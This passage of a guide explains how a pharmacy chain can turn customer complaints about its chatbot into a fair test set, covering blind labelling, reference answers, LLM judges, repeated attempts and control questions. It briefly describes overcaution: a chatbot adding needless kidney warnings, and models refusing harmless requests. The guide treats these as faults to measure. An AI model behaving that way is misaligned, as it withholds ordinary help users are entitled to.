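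Grouping complaints by fault matters because a single fault can produce hundreds of them. If 200 customers report the same confusion between two tablets and 10 report other faults, a test set containing all 210 complaints mostly tests one fix. The chain can keep a few varied examples from each group and record the group's size. When deciding what to fix first, it should also consider how often each subject comes up in its traffic. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* warns that engineers who follow the ratings may concentrate on extreme cases and neglect typical use.

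Each case also needs a correct answer, or at least a clear description of the fault. Langfuse warns developers not to store the disliked answer as the expected one, a mistake that can happen when software copies conversations into a test set in bulk. Anthropic's engineers recommend writing a reference answer and confirming that it passes every check. If a leading model fails a case on all of many attempts, they first suspect that the test case is faulty.

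The developer should then check both for the reported fault and for the overall quality of the answer. OpenAI does this with conversations in which users flagged factual errors, measuring how often a new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. A chatbot might correct a dose but drop the kidney warning, which only the check of overall quality would catch.

A judge asked only which of two answers is better can miss that one of them corrects the fault named in the complaint. In the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, an LLM judge chose a good answer over a nearly identical copy with a planted error at least 96% of the time, but it did much worse when the corrected and uncorrected answers also differed in other ways. Telling the judge what the fault was and asking whether it remains avoids some of this difficulty.

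One attempt at each question is often too few. A chatbot that still makes a particular mistake 20% of the time has an 80% chance of passing one attempt, a 33% chance of passing five in a row, and an 11% chance of passing ten in a row. Anthropic's engineers expect a pass rate close to 100% on tests of things a system used to do correctly, so even one failure is worth investigating.

If the chatbot passes all the complaints, the developer may only have adjusted it to those particular questions. The chain can guard against this by hiding some complaints from the people who fix the chatbot. OpenAI took a similar precaution in its safety test of GPT-6 Astra, in which half the attacks came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data.

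### Labelling without the user's rating

Annotators should judge the answer before they know what the customer thought of it. The evidence for this is indirect. As noted earlier, seeing an automatic grade first can sway people, and a customer's angry reply might do the same. To hide the customer's opinion, the developer can end the transcript at the answer and mix the complaints with ordinary cases.

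Hiding the complaint from the pharmacists also withholds useful information, because the customer may have spotted a real error that the pharmacists missed. After they have labelled the answer, the developer can show them the complaint and ask for a second label. The quality estimate should use only the first labels. Otherwise, answers with complaints would fail more often simply because they were checked twice and the others once.

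Two pharmacists can label each case separately, and a third can label the cases where they disagree. If they disagree as often as HealthBench's physicians did, 500 cases would need about 1,110 labels, compared with 1,500 if all three labelled every case.

Having a second pharmacist review only the answers that the first one failed would save money, but it biases the result. In the earlier example, a chatbot whose true quality was 80% scored 74% because 10% of the labels were wrong. Correcting every mistake among the fails would raise the score to 82%, because the bad answers labelled as passes would remain uncorrected. The second pharmacist also needs to review a random sample of the passes.

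The chain should store all these labels and keep dated copies of the test set. If it later decides that every ibuprofen answer needs a warning, it can find the affected cases and relabel them. Without a dated copy, it could not tell whether a score had changed because of the chatbot or the new rule.

### Questions with known good answers

A developer who tests only for missing warnings may end up with a chatbot that warns about everything. It could pass every test based on a complaint about ibuprofen while adding kidney warnings to answers about hand cream. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times. The engineers included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that did not, such as who founded Apple. They needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right. OpenAI measures both how often its models refuse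 harmless requests and how safely they handle harmful ones.

The chain can take these questions from audits, choosing ones whose answers its pharmacists passed. It can also add questions that closely resemble the complaints, such as one about a painkiller that needs no kidney warning. If a change spoils 5% of good answers, a set of 60 such questions has a 95% chance of including at least one spoiled answer.

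Choosing questions that the current version answered well reverses the selection error, making the new version look worse by comparison. In the earlier example of two equally good versions, the current version would have a recorded score of 100% on these questions, and the new version would score about 90%. The developer should again run both versions and read the new failures before concluding that the new version is worse.

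### When one expert is enough

A small team can reasonably rely on one expert when official guidance or a written rule settles most of the cases, because a second expert would mainly look up the same information. One expert can also be enough if that person sets the standard. For example, if a pharmacy chain's chief pharmacist decides what its chatbot may say, the chief pharmacist's labels show whether the chatbot complies, even if other pharmacists would have chosen a different policy.

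A small test set may also be enough early in a project because, as Anthropic's engineers point out, changes to a new system often have large effects. With 40 questions, a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 80% is unlikely to be chance, but a rise from 90% to 92% could easily be. A small version of the full design might use 100 random cases, 50 complaints and 50 questions with known good answers. One expert, spending five minutes on each, could label them in about 17 hours, for about $1,400 at Mercor's average rate. If about 92% of the random cases passed, the margin of error would be roughly 5 percentage points, before allowing for the expert's leniency.

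One expert can't establish what pharmacists in general would accept. In the earlier example, a single pharmacist's leniency put the score off by about 14 percentage points. The team also needs other opinions when two versions differ mainly in style, or when an answer carries a serious risk that the rules don't cover.

The expert can check for slips by labelling some cases again a few weeks later, without seeing the first labels. To look for differences of opinion, the team could hire a second expert for half a day to label 50 cases. It should choose these at random, because the first expert may not recognise which cases are debatable. Even if the two experts agree on all 50, they might still disagree on up to about 6% of all cases. If they disagree on 10 of the 50, the team should find out why before either expert labels any more.
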